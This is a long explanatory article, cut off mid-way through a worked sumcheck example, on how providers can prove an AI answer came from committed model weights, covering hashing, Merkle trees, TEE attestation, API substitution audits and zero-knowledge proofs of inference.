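# Proving that an AI answer came from a fixed model: hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proofs of inference

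## Weights, commitments and the claim to be proved

Verifiable inference is a family of techniques that let whoever runs an AI model show that a given answer came from one particular model. "Inference" means running a trained model. People who pay for a named model over the internet receive only text, and the seller can save money by running a cheaper model under the same name. Verification also matters when a company lets an AI system deal with outsiders on its behalf, because the company can alter the system between conversations. Developers have their own reason to want it, since an insider could tamper with a model after its release. According to the *AViD Workshop 2026* page on the site of FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, Anthropic has publicly committed to a prototype that makes outputs "attributable to a specific set of model weights."

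Suppose firm A sells industrial pumps and uses an AI agent to negotiate contracts with buyers, including firm B. An auditor whom both firms trust has tested the agent and found that it discloses known defects when a buyer asks. Firm A then publishes a commitment, a short string of characters that identifies the model the auditor tested. A would still gain by retuning the agent before a large sale so that it evades questions about defects, and B, who sees only the agent's messages, wants a way to rule this out. Here A is the provider, the party that runs the model and makes the claim about it, and B is the verifier, the party that checks the claim.

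### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a long calculation that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same afterwards unless somebody changes them. The architecture is the plan of the calculation, which specifies what gets multiplied by what. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 32 billion weights in 64 layers.

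The model calculates with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model starts from a sequence of tokens called the prompt. In one forward pass, the computer runs this sequence through all the layers and scores every token in the vocabulary as the possible next token. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest score. Random sampling turns the scores into probabilities and draws from them, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. The computer appends the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the process until it produces a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit.

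Random sampling would let A blame an odd answer on chance, unless a fixed formula determines every draw from one starting number, the seed. Solberg (2026) gives such a formula in whole numbers in *Sable*, a proof system for language models. Each candidate token gets an integer share, the shares add up to Z, and the seed yields a 30-bit number u for each position. The winning point is w = ⌊uZ/2³⁰⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. If the shares are 600, 300 and 100 and w = 720, the second token wins, because 720 is past the first 600 but within the next 300. Anyone with the same shares and seed gets the same token.

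A verifier who already has the answer can also avoid regenerating it token by token. The scores at each position depend only on the tokens before it, so a single pass over the prompt and answer together gives the scores at every position. The verifier can then check each token against the rule that should have picked it.

Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 32 billion weights takes up about 64 gigabytes. Quantization stores the weights less precisely. In GGUF, a popular file format for running models on one's own machine, each block of weights shares a scale, and each weight is stored as a small whole number, often of 4 bits. Multiplying that number by the scale gives roughly the original weight (Liu and Tsai, 2026, *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*). At 4 bits, the 64 gigabytes shrink to a little over 16. The quantized model costs less to run and usually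 performs a bit worse, which makes it the obvious substitute for a dishonest seller to use.

### Fixing the weights in advance

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, and nobody knows how to find two files with the same string. Under SHA-256, the word "hello" gives a string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3, although the two words differ by a single bit when stored. Likewise, if A alters one of 32 billion weights, the hash of the weight file changes completely. A hash that A publishes in January therefore commits A to the January weights.

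If A hashes the whole file at once, nobody can check one small part without going through all of it. A Merkle tree avoids this. A cuts the file into pieces, hashes each piece, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. A publishes the root. To show that a piece belongs to the file, A gives B the piece and the neighbouring hash at each level, and B recomputes the path up to the root. For a billion pieces, the path is about thirty hashes long.

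A plain root of this kind suits open weights, since anyone can download them and recompute the root. It suits secret weights badly, because someone who guesses the weights can confirm the guess, and every piece that A opens during a proof is permanently revealed. Solberg's system uses a plain root and opens some pieces in every proof, and he calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a closed model completely. A hiding commitment mixes random values into the data before hashing, so the published string reveals nothing about the weights. A provider with secret weights needs a hiding commitment and a proof that never reveals the pieces themselves.

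With a digital signature, the holder of a private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Signing the hash of a model only ties the file to a publisher. Liu and Tsai point out that a third party can quantize a signed model, hide a backdoor in the result and validly sign that too, because no signature links the two files. Similarly, firm A's signature on a message would show B that A sent it, but not which model wrote it.

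A nonce is a random number used once. B sends a new one with each request, and A must incorporate it into the evidence, so A cannot reuse earlier evidence. In Solberg's design, the nonce is also an input to the seed, so A cannot keep redrawing until the agent produces the sentence A prefers. A could still refuse to answer and hope that the next request's nonce leads to a preferred sentence.

### Different, but by how much?

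Comparing two hashes shows only whether they match. An agent retuned to conceal defects produces a mismatch, but so does a harmless rebuild of the honest agent. Liu and Tsai show how easily a harmless mismatch can arise. The same weights and recipe can produce a quantized file with different bytes if the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) fuses a multiplication and an addition into one rounding step. One compiler setting removed the discrepancy on all the machines they tried and changed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.06%.

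Liu and Tsai also checked the 200 most-downloaded GGUF collections on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Of the 198 with usable files, none came with enough information for an outsider to rebuild the files exactly. For four of the collections, they supplied the missing compiler setting and, for some models, the list of which parts get which precision. With that information, 7 of 8 files came out identical to the last bit on ordinary x86 processors. So a mismatch often has an innocent explanation, and A could always offer one. B's only safe policy is to treat any mismatch as a failed check and ask A for a new commitment and a new audit.

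### The claim, written out

The claim that A wants to prove fits on one line:

y = F(W, x, r)

Here y is the answer, F the calculation, W the weights, x the input and r the seed. A must have published the commitment to W before the pump sale, because a later commitment could be to any weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a provider that first publishes a hash of the weights and later returns a proof about that hash with each answer.

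Each symbol has to cover more than its name suggests. For instance, the system prompt, which the provider places before the user's text and usually doesn't show to the user, can change an agent's behavior as thoroughly as retuning the model.

| Symbol | What it must include | What A could do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| W | Every weight, at the precision in actual use | Run a retuned or 4-bit copy |
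| F | Architecture, rounding rules, constants, tokenizer | Skip layers or cut corners in the arithmetic |
| x | System prompt, the template that wraps each message, earlier turns, text from tools, B's message | Put "avoid the subject of defects" in front |
| r | B's nonce | Redraw until the answer suits |
| y | Every token, plus the rule for stopping | Cut the answer short |

The stopping rule is easy to overlook, but without it, as Solberg notes, any beginning of a valid answer would also count as valid. B could receive "The pump meets your specification, except below freezing" without its last three words, and the proof would still verify.

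The public statement of a piece of evidence is the exact list of things that the evidence ties together. Solberg's consists of the commitment, the decoding policy (temperature, maximum length, stop tokens), the prompt, the answer and the nonce. He wants B to take the commitment and a hash of all the other constants from a public registry, never from A's server, which could pick them to fit. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, a design for companies that keep their models secret, commits to a configuration with fourteen entries, including number format, tokenizer, hidden text and sampling rule. Solberg counts the system prompt as part of x, which B sees in full, while Song puts it under the commitment, where it stays hidden. A negotiator who has told its agent the lowest acceptable price would want the system prompt hidden.

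### Why the answers alone settle little

Without any of this, B could still watch how the agent behaves. Researchers have done the equivalent with sellers of model access, and the results are respectable statistical evidence but weak proof.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares about ten completions for each of 25 prompts from a service with as many from a reference copy of the model. The test counts how often two completions have the same token in the same place, within each set and across the two. If agreement across the sets is clearly lower, the sources differ. The test's median power, the share of real alterations it catches, was 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company offers a model) for four of Meta's Llama models. Encouragingly for B, it also caught light retuning, one pass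 over 1,000 training examples, more than half the time, even when those examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

A seller can evade the equality test by sending only some requests to a quantized copy. When Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) simulated this with 20% of requests in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, the test's power fell to about 5%, the same rate at which it wrongly flags honest sellers. Classifiers that they trained to tell full-precision text from 8-bit text scored between 48% and 52%, about the same as guessing. Exact comparison can instead flag honest sellers. Over 100 prompts with greedy decoding, commercial services never exactly reproduced the output of a local copy, probably because graphics processors and serving software round differently.

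Later work has overcome much of this difficulty. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) allow for variation among honest sellers in temperature, repetition penalties and default prompts. These choices shift a whole batch of answers together, whereas a substitute model makes a few individual answers look strange. The method scores how surprising each answer is under the claimed model, fits one temperature to the batch to absorb the common shift, and counts the answers that still lie more than three standard deviations out. With 200 requests, a tenth of them sent to a substitute, power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. The equality test, once adjusted to tolerate the same honest variation, had no power in the short-answer settings where the paper compared the two methods. On long answers, however, one deployment of the previous release of the same model still passed the audit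 at least 93% of the time. Endpoints with 4-bit weights passed on short answers, while one that ran the right model behind its own system prompt was flagged in 79% to 99% of audits.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, check a model's identity without using its weights. They ask five trivial multiple-choice questions, such as picking a number, 50 times each and compare the pattern of answers with the official service's. An audit costs under five cents, and for the four models on which they varied the number of requests, more than 99.5% of verdicts were right. But the method tests behaviour, so it can reject the correct model. The audit rejected OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol every time they gave it a persona or a much longer context.

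Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined unofficial resellers of well-known models in *Real Money, Fake Models*, and 11 of 24 endpoints failed a check of their behavioural fingerprint. They note that a fingerprint match supports a model's identity without proving it, and that passing once does not establish anything about later requests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports a more sensitive method that detects a single step of retuning, but it needs the numerical probabilities behind each token, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model access, return them.

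B is worse placed than any of these testers. It has no copy of A's model and no official service to compare with, only the agent's past behaviour. It may exchange twenty messages with the agent, while the tests need hundreds. A can recognise test questions and route them to the January model. And a verdict on a batch would not help much with the message that matters, the one about the defect.

Better evidence has to come from A's side, and people disagree about what kind. Some want A to run the agent on processors that attest to their own state by signing a record of the software they are running with a key inside the chip. Others want every answer to come with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the committed weights produced the answer, so that B need not trust a chip maker. Those who find full proofs too slow or too expensive prefer to rerun the computation or check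 a random part of it. Some doubt that B is asking for the right thing, because B cares about how the agent will act, and an agent with the same weights can receive new instructions every day.

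## The case for trusted hardware

Firm A could run its agent in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that A can switch on and off but cannot inspect or change, even if A owns the machine. The processor signs a record of the software that starts there. This signed record is called an attestation, and B checks its signature much as it would any other.

The main argument for trusted hardware is that it works with the models and software companies already use. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of the confidential mode of Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), reports that applications run in it unchanged. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells access to open models on attested machines, uses the standard version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, and has packaged models as large as Moonshot's Kimi K2 (554 GB).

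Attestation also avoids the rounding problem that defeats exact comparison of answers. B does not need to compare the answer with one from a reference copy, because the attestation identifies the software that produced it, and any rounding on that machine was part of the real computation. A can also keep its weights secret. But B has to trust the chip makers and believe that the isolation holds against an owner who can open the case, and researchers have broken such protections before.

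### Starting a machine that its owner cannot enter

On an ordinary cloud server, a program called the hypervisor runs virtual machines, each a complete computer in software, and can read or change anything inside them. A confidential virtual machine blocks this access. The processor encrypts the machine's memory, so the hypervisor can decide when the machine runs but can read only encrypted data. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

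A still chooses which software to start, and nothing prevents A from starting a doctored copy. Measured boot makes the choice visible. The hardware hashes the firmware, which is the first code to run, before the machine starts. The firmware then hashes the kernel (the core of the operating system) and the kernel's settings before handing over control, and each later stage does the same for whatever it starts. These hashes go into registers that follow one rule:

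new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Software can extend a register this way but cannot set it to a value of its choice. If A adds an extra program to the sequence, the final value changes, and A cannot change it back to the expected value.

According to *Verifying Your Deployment*, by the Canadian AI company Cohere, a register called MRTD on Intel machines holds the measurement of the initial firmware. Four more registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, hold measurements of the firmware's configuration, the kernel and its settings, the operating system and the workload. Cohere also runs AMD machines on Microsoft's cloud, where a virtual security chip keeps a similar set of registers and the AMD hardware measures the firmware that runs that chip.

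Software inside the virtual machine can then request a signed report. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, describe the steps on Intel hardware. The processor puts the register values in a report, along with a short field called REPORTDATA that the software can fill as it likes, and adds a code that only this processor can compute. A's hypervisor passes the report to the quoting enclave, a small protected program from Intel. The enclave checks the code to detect any edits made on the way, then signs the contents to produce a quote.

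B needs the right values to compare with. Tinfoil commits each release's configuration to a public repository, as its *Backend infrastructure* explains, and publishes the expected measurements in a log that nobody can edit afterwards. An outsider can rebuild Tinfoil's virtual machine image byte for byte from the source code and get the same measurement.

### What the GPU's report covers

Most of a large model's arithmetic happens on GPUs, so the CPU's quote covers only part of the machine. Data travels between the chips over a link that A can tap, and A could plug in a GPU with no protection.

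Nvidia introduced a confidential mode for GPUs with its H100 generation. Each of these GPUs has its own secret key, fused into the silicon during manufacturing. When the virtual machine starts, its Nvidia driver and the GPU establish a shared secret through a handshake, then derive session keys from it to protect the data passing between them.

Gu and colleagues traced how the virtual machine then checks the GPU. It collects a chain of five certificates that ends at Nvidia's root certificate, and swaps in its own copy of the root so that a compromised driver cannot supply a false one. It checks with Nvidia's online service whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. It then requests the GPU's report, which the GPU signs with a key derived from the fused secret and from measurements of its own firmware. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as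 a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The virtual machine downloads Nvidia's reference values for that driver and firmware version and compares them with the report. If any value differs, the GPU fails the check. Otherwise, the user can set the GPU to its ready state.

Tinfoil's virtual machine aborts startup if a GPU fails the check, and the program that does the checking is part of the measured software. By verifying the CPU's quote, B also verifies that the GPU check took place, so B does not have to repeat it.

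But none of it concerns the model. A genuine H100 in the right mode, with approved firmware, produces the same report whether it is running the agent that the auditor tested or one that A retuned last night. COCOON is a network of GPU machines that handles payments on the TON blockchain. Its documentation, *GPU Confidential Computing*, lists the integrity of the model among the things that GPU attestation does not prove. People can easily miss this, because "the GPU passed attestation" sounds like a statement about the whole service.

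The CPU's quote has the same gap by default. Measured boot records what the machine loads at startup, and the server normally reads the weights from disk after that. To close the gap, the measured software on the CPU side has to tie the weights to the quote.

### Binding the weights

One way is for the server to hash the weights as it loads them. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes this for a secret model behind an open-source server. Anyone can read the server's code and confirm that it hashes whatever it loads and puts the result into REPORTDATA or a measurement register. B trusts the hash because B has checked the program that computed it, so B never needs to see the weights.

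The server has to copy the weights into protected memory, hash that copy and then use the same copy. If it instead hashed the file on disk and then read the file again to load it, A, who controls the disk, could swap the file between the two reads.

Alternatively, the kernel can check the weights piece by piece as the server reads them. Tinfoil and COCOON both do this with dm-verity, a part of Linux that Android phones have used since 2013 to detect tampering with their system files. It uses a Merkle tree. Tinfoil's packaging tool hashes each block of 4,096 bytes, then hashes those hashes in groups of 128 instead of pairs. Kimi K2's 554 GB make about 135 million blocks, but only four layers of hashes separate a block from the root. The tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the image.

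Tinfoil lists the root hash in a configuration file and puts the hash of that file on the kernel command line, the string of settings that the kernel receives when it starts. Measured boot covers the command line, so the measurement depends on every weight before the machine reads any of them.

When vLLM reads part of the weight file, the kernel fetches the block, hashes it and follows the path up to the root. vLLM gets the data if the values match and a read error if even one bit is wrong, so A can replace the disk at any time but can only cause a failure. A publisher's signature on the file gives weaker protection because, as Tinfoil points out, a hostile hypervisor could alter the disk after the server has checked the signature. Tinfoil's package contains the whole download from the model's page, so the root also covers the model's configuration files.

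This suits firm A, whose model is secret. The auditor can build the package from the weights it tested and publish the root hash. B sees the same root in the measured configuration and learns nothing else about the weights, because no part of the tree has to leave A's machine. The root is not a hiding commitment, but that seems a minor concern for A.

Once the weights are in GPU memory, other mechanisms protect them instead of dm-verity. The virtual machine encrypts the data with a session key and places it in a shared buffer. The GPU fetches the data, checks that it has not been altered, and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. Each transfer uses a new counter value, so A cannot replay an old transfer. The GPU also blocks the host's direct access to the protected region and to most of its control registers. Gu and colleagues read the whole 16 MB register space of an H100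 in confidential mode, and 99.78% of the fields returned zero. They could not tell what the 1,042 fields that still returned values were for, and they ask Nvidia to explain them.

The largest models need several GPUs. Gu and colleagues could not test this setup because their H100 system did not support it in confidential mode. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips also encrypt traffic between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), so the weights are protected in CPU memory, in GPU memory and in transit between them.

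That leaves the serving software, which has full access to the weights. Some serving programs can load an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour, while they are running. Retuning an agent this way would not change the original weight file or its root hash. So whoever reviews the measured software for B should confirm that its configuration prevents adapters from being loaded, or that the server hashes them too.

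### From the machine to one message

At this point B has evidence that some machine runs the right software with the right weights. A could show B that machine's quote and then answer from a different machine. To prevent this, the server in the confidential virtual machine creates a pair of keys when it starts and never releases the private one. A full exchange then goes like this:

1. B sends a nonce.
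2. The server puts the hash of its public key and B's nonce into REPORTDATA and requests a quote.
3. B checks that the signature leads back to Intel or AMD, that the measurements match the published ones, that the weights hash is the one the auditor named, and that REPORTDATA contains B's nonce and the server's key.
4. B asks whether the pump has known defects. The server runs the model, hashes the question and the answer, and signs the two hashes together with the weights hash and the nonce.
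5. B hashes the messages it sent and received and checks them against the signature.

The private key exists only inside the attested machine, so a signature that passes step 5 must have come from that machine. *KNOX* (2026), a system for controlling AI agents with attested hardware, follows this pattern. It hashes the weights once per run and each input and output once per call, and the paper concludes that the output came from the model with that weights hash. *AIR v1* (2026), a draft internet standard, defines a signed receipt for a single request. The receipt includes the model's identity, the hashes of the input and output, and a link to the attestation.

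B can show a signed answer to a court, but many services don't sign answers. Instead, they tie the key of the encrypted connection to the quote, so the client knows that its connection ends inside the attested machine. This is enough to convince B during the conversation, but it's not much use in a dispute six months later, because both ends of an encrypted connection hold the same session keys, so B could have invented the transcript.

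Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes two ways to check freshness. On AMD machines, the client's software sends a new nonce each time it fetches the server's key. On Intel machines, an Intel service checks the attestation and issues a token that expires within a few minutes, and the client accepts any token that is still valid.

The parts of the claim y = F(W, x, r) end up in different places:

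| Part of the claim | Where B finds the evidence |
|---|---|
| W, the weights | Root hash in the measured boot settings, or a hash computed by the measured server |
| F, the calculation | Boot measurements of the serving software, plus the GPU's report on its firmware and mode |
| x and y, input and answer | Hashes in the signed answer |
| r, the randomness | The measured software draws it, and B's nonce shows that the evidence is new |

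The entry for x covers only what the server's code hashes. If the code hashes B's message but leaves out A's system prompt, B learns nothing about the system prompt from the entry.

### Evidence for models, datasets and conversations

Researchers had such a chain working on a small scale by 2024. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs*, ran an image classifier with three convolutional layers inside an older kind of Intel enclave, which produced attestations tying each output to an input and a model. One hundred classifications took about 70 milliseconds, and making the attestation took under 7. The classifier ran only on the CPU, which would be impractical for a large language model.

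PAL\*M, by Chantasantitam and colleagues, extends the idea to language models on an Intel TDX server with one Nvidia H100. For a single answer, it hashes the question q, the model M, the tokenizer T and the answer r, and attests that r = M(T(q)). For a conversation, it also hashes the history and attests that r = M(T(history ‖ q)). This matters if B asks about defects in the twelfth message, because the answer depends on the previous eleven. B can compute the history's hash from the transcript. PAL\*M puts all these hashes into REPORTDATA with the requester's challenge and the name of the operation, so each proof has its own quote.

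PAL\*M can also attest to changes in a model. When it quantizes a model, the quote contains the hash of the original, the hash of the result and the method. Suppose A audits its agent at 16 bits per weight and serves it at 4 bits to save money. Signatures alone would not link the two files, but a quote from PAL\*M would show B that the 4-bit file came from the audited one by the named method and that nobody added a backdoor during the conversion. A could also show that it fine-tuned the audited model on a particular dataset, and B could then ask for the new audit that fine-tuning calls for.

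Datasets raise a difficulty of their own, because a training set may be too large for protected memory. The program then reads records from A's disk in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different value for each order. PAL\*M turns each record dᵢ, joined with its position i, into a large number and multiplies the numbers together:

product of h(dᵢ ‖ i) over all records, modulo a 2,048-bit prime

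Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so random sampling does not change the product. If A swaps two records on the disk, their positions no longer match and the product changes.

The researchers compared running times with the same work on the same protected machine without PAL\*M's measurements:

| Operation | Without | With | Extra, as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question to Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 66% |
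| A session of 50 questions to the same model | 227 s | 256 s | 11% |
| Quantizing the same model | 774 s | 813 s | 5% |
| Fine-tuning the same model, data on disk | 258 min | 262 min | 1% |
| Training GPT-2, data on disk | 401 min | 425 min | 6% |
| Preprocessing a text dataset, data on disk | 236 s | 379 s | 38% |

The 66% overhead mostly reflects how the test was set up. Of the 29 extra seconds, 27 went on hashing the 15 GB model, and producing the CPU and GPU evidence took less than one. The overhead would be very small for a server that hashes its weights once and then answers questions all day. Very large models would almost have to be hashed only once, since hashing Kimi K2 at the speed of this test would take about 15 minutes. The paper's headline figure of under 11% for common operations is slightly low, because the 50-question session with Llama had an overhead of 11.4%. Two smaller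 models had overheads of 3.8% and 6.7%.

Chantasantitam and colleagues also modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols, and confirmed that a dishonest host cannot forge, replay or alter the evidence. They assumed that Intel's and Nvidia's hardware works as intended, and excluded physical attacks and leaks through side channels such as timing. The result therefore supports the protocol's design but doesn't show whether the chips themselves can be broken.

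### A design built for secrecy

Most work on confidential computing for AI aims instead to keep data or weights secret. The best-known design from a leading AI company is *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security firm Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic. It deals with three parties who do not trust one another: the model owner, the user who sends the data, and the cloud company that owns the machines.

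The design has three components. In the first, the model owner encrypts the weights, so cloud storage holds only ciphertext. A key management service, a protected system that stores keys and controls who may use them, keeps the decryption key.

The second is the inference service. A small program outside the protected region starts the enclave and relays its traffic. The enclave sends the key management service an attestation containing a temporary public key. If the attestation is valid, the key management service encrypts the weights key to that public key and returns it, and the enclave decrypts and loads the model. The user can also check the attestation and encrypt a question so that only the enclave can read it. The paper favors accelerators with built-in confidential features. It also allows for a CPU enclave controlling an unprotected accelerator, but warns that this is not fully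 secure.

The third component is the environment used to build the enclave program. According to the paper, the source code must be open to the parties who rely on it, but this is not enough because whoever compiles the program could add something. The paper proposes three remedies: each party can rebuild the program and compare results, experts can check the finished program against its source, or everyone can use a program that a third party has built and vetted.

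B could use almost all of this, but as it stands the design would not show B which model had answered. The enclave program is a general loader, and the paper recommends making it independent of the weights so that the same program can serve many models. Its measurement is then the same for the audited agent and the retuned one. The key management service doesn't help B either, because A decides which weights to encrypt. To fix this, the loader would only have to hash the weights after decrypting them and put the hash into its attestation, as *Attestable Audit* describes. Anthropic's promised prototype for tying outputs to specific weights would need a similar step if it built on this design.

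OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released a standard in September 2026 that also serves the model's owner. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that a broker withholds the decryption key until the customer's machine shows that it meets conditions the developer has signed. OPAQUE has run the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, though its public demonstration uses made-up evidence. The standard lets a developer know where its weights are running, but it does not let people who receive the model's answers know which weights produced them.

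### What clients of live services can check

Several companies now sell inference on attested machines, and their documentation shows whether a client can verify the weights or only that its data stays private.

Tinfoil lets a client check the weights. The client software fetches the attestation, follows the signatures back to the chip maker, compares the measurements with the public log and confirms that the connection ends at the attested key. For an open model, anyone can download the weights, rebuild the package and see whether the root hash matches. For a private model, clients can see that the root hash stays the same from day to day, but they need an auditor like A's to tell them which weights it represents.

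However, clients normally connect to a router, which runs in its own TEE and forwards requests to the machine with the model. The router contains a fixed list that matches each model name to a source repository, but it accepts the latest release from that repository, so Tinfoil could change the weights by publishing a new release. The change would appear in the public log and in the router's published list of each model's release and expected measurement. A client that needs a particular set of weights therefore has to check that list and pin the measurement it wants.

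COCOON also lets clients check the weights because, according to its documentation, a machine might otherwise run a cheaper model. Each machine advertises the model's name with its dm-verity hash, and the kernel enforces the hash. The GPU check happens at start-up, and the certificate the client receives does not include its result, so the client relies on the measured start-up script to stop a machine with a bad GPU. For now, each virtual machine can use only one GPU, which limits model size.

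Cohere's service is the most conventional product of the three, and its evidence concerns privacy. On 16 September 2026, the company launched an encrypted version of Model Vault, its service for customers who want dedicated machines (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). It uses TDX or SEV-SNP with Nvidia H100s and runs open models from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Alibaba and Mistral. The client's software checks both CPU and GPU evidence before it sends anything, and every response comes with an attestation certificate. In its *Security Model*, Cohere promises that neither it nor the cloud provider can read a customer's prompts, and that a customer would detect any substitution of the serving code.

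Cohere lists the fields that a customer can inspect, including the firmware, kernel, workload, container policy and GPU driver, but none of them is a hash of the model. The measurements also cover a read-only file system and the approved containers. Weights stored in either would be covered too, but the documentation doesn't say they are stored there. A customer can therefore be fairly confident about who can read its data but still has to take Cohere's word for which model processes it. Since all the models are open, Cohere could easily fix this by publishing a root hash for each one.

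Outside checks have the same gap. *Is private inference real yet?* is a public page that automatically tests several attested services every day. It checks whether the nonce comes back, whether the CPU's quote is valid, whether the quote covers the encryption key and whether the GPU passed, but it has no column for the weights. In its May 2026 results, only one of 22 entries passed every required test, though some failures were due solely to timeouts or discontinued models.

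The same page records a case in which the model did change. On 5 May 2026, a client asked NEAR AI, one of the listed services, for DeepSeek-V3.1 and got Qwen3.5-122B, a different company's model, without any notice. The client detected the switch by comparing the model name in the response with the name it had requested. B would have to compare the weights hash instead, because firm A's retuned agent would have the same name as the one the auditor tested.

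## The case for zero-knowledge proofs

Everything B learns from an attestation depends on a key that a chip maker put into a processor. If A extracted such a key, it could sign a report about a machine that does not exist, and all of B's checks would pass. A zero-knowledge proof needs no such key. A sends B a proof file along with the answer, and B runs a program that checks the file against the question, the answer and the published commitment. If the program accepts, B can conclude that the committed weights produced that answer, and B learns nothing else about them. The program can still accept a false claim by chance. Soundness is the property that limits this probability, and designers can make it as small as they like by using larger numbers.

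It then doesn't matter to B which machine A used. Song points out that attestation ties a provider to particular GPUs and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, whereas the arithmetic in a proof is the same on any hardware. Schemes in which several parties rerun the model also need at least one honest party with a copy of the weights, and a proof does not.

The proof also remains useful after the sale. Suppose the pump fails two years later and A denies having retuned its agent. An arbitrator can run the same program on B's stored proof and the commitment that A published in January, without help from A or a chip maker. If B had kept a signed attestation instead, the arbitrator would also have to find out whether anyone had broken that kind of chip before the sale. Solberg argues that only cryptographic proofs let anyone check an answer at any later time without the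 weights. However, the system in *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) relies on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms. A large quantum computer could solve that problem, so someone who had one could forge a proof and pass it off as an old one. Solberg's system avoids this weakness because it relies on hash functions.

The main attraction of zero-knowledge proofs is that they can verify an answer while keeping the model's weights secret. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* points out that owners will not hand over the weights to be checked, because training a large model costs a great deal. Rerunning the model is a good way to check an answer when the weights are open. Song notes that it also requires the full hidden context and the random seed, and the customer of a closed model has none of these. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026)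 presents a prototype, FlashProve. Anthropic expects such proofs to be useful in consumer products, in a company's own security and perhaps in checking whether developers comply with limits on the pace of AI development.

The drawback is that making a proof takes tens of times as much computing as producing the answer. Most of the effort in this field goes into reducing that multiple, and the steps below show where the work is.

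### Rewriting the model in whole numbers

GPUs calculate with floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after each step, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right result, so the usual approach is to build a version of the model that uses integers and prove that version's calculation instead.

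Solberg's system, Sable, converts each weight to a whole number from −127 to 127, with one scale for each column of weights. In a column with the scale 1/256, a weight of 0.37 becomes 95, because 95/256 is about 0.371. The numbers passed between layers have 24 bits, and the model shortens them to 8 bits before each multiplication. Sums of products are then exact regardless of the order in which the GPU adds them, and the model applies the scale once at the end, with a fixed rounding rule. Lookup tables replace functions that need more than sums and products, such as exponentials. Converting Qwen2.5-32B this way takes less than four minutes on one GPU. The converted model predicts text somewhat worse than the original, which gives A a reason to serve the original but generate proofs with the converted model.

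### Committing before the checks begin

A commits to the weights once, when it publishes the model. This takes about 39 minutes for FlashProve, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). Then, for every answer, A runs the stand-in over the prompt and the answer, records the intermediate values, known as the trace, and commits to them. A has to commit before B tests the trace at random points, because A could prepare a false trace that passes at any point it knew in advance.

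For a text of 16,384 tokens, Qwen2.5-32B produces a trace of about 600 billion numbers, which would fill more than two terabytes at four bytes each. Solberg's prover therefore goes through the model twice. It first builds each layer's part of the trace in turn, commits to it, and keeps only the layer's output. It then works backward from the answer to the prompt, rebuilding each layer's part and proving it.

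### A matrix product, worked modulo 97

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying tables of numbers, or matrices. Let W be a tiny table of weights and H the numbers that arrive from the layer before:

W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], H = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], WH = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

Each entry of the product combines a row of W with a column of H. For example, the last entry is 3×6 + 4×8 = 50. In a real model, B would have to run the layer and know the secret weights to redo the multiplication. The sumcheck protocol instead lets B test the whole product with a few numbers.

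Proof systems work modulo a prime, meaning they keep only the remainder after dividing each number by the prime. For example, modulo 97, 100 becomes 3. This keeps every number small and still allows division by anything except zero.

The protocol also needs a way to read a table at places where it has no entries. Number the rows and columns 0 and 1. Only one formula that is linear in the row x and linear in the column y matches all four entries of the product:

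C(x, y) = 19(1−x)(1−y) + 22(1−x)y + 43x(1−y) + 50xy

This formula is the table's extension, and it has a value at any row and column, including row 2 and column 3. If A changes one entry of the table, the extension changes almost everywhere, so checking it at one random point tests the whole table.

The extension of the product also follows the ordinary rule for multiplying matrices. At row 2, W's extension gives the numbers 5 and 6, and at column 3, H's gives 8 and 10, so C(2, 3) should equal 5×8 + 6×10. The two terms belong to the positions 0 and 1 that W's columns share with H's rows. Replacing that position with a variable t turns W's part into 5 + t and H's part into 8 + 2t. The exchange then runs as follows:

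1. B picks row point 2 and column point 3 at random. The claimed product gives C(2, 3) = 38 − 66 − 172 + 300 = 100, which is 3 modulo 97.
2. A sends the polynomial g(t) = (5 + t)(8 + 2t), multiplied out as 40 + 18t + 2t².
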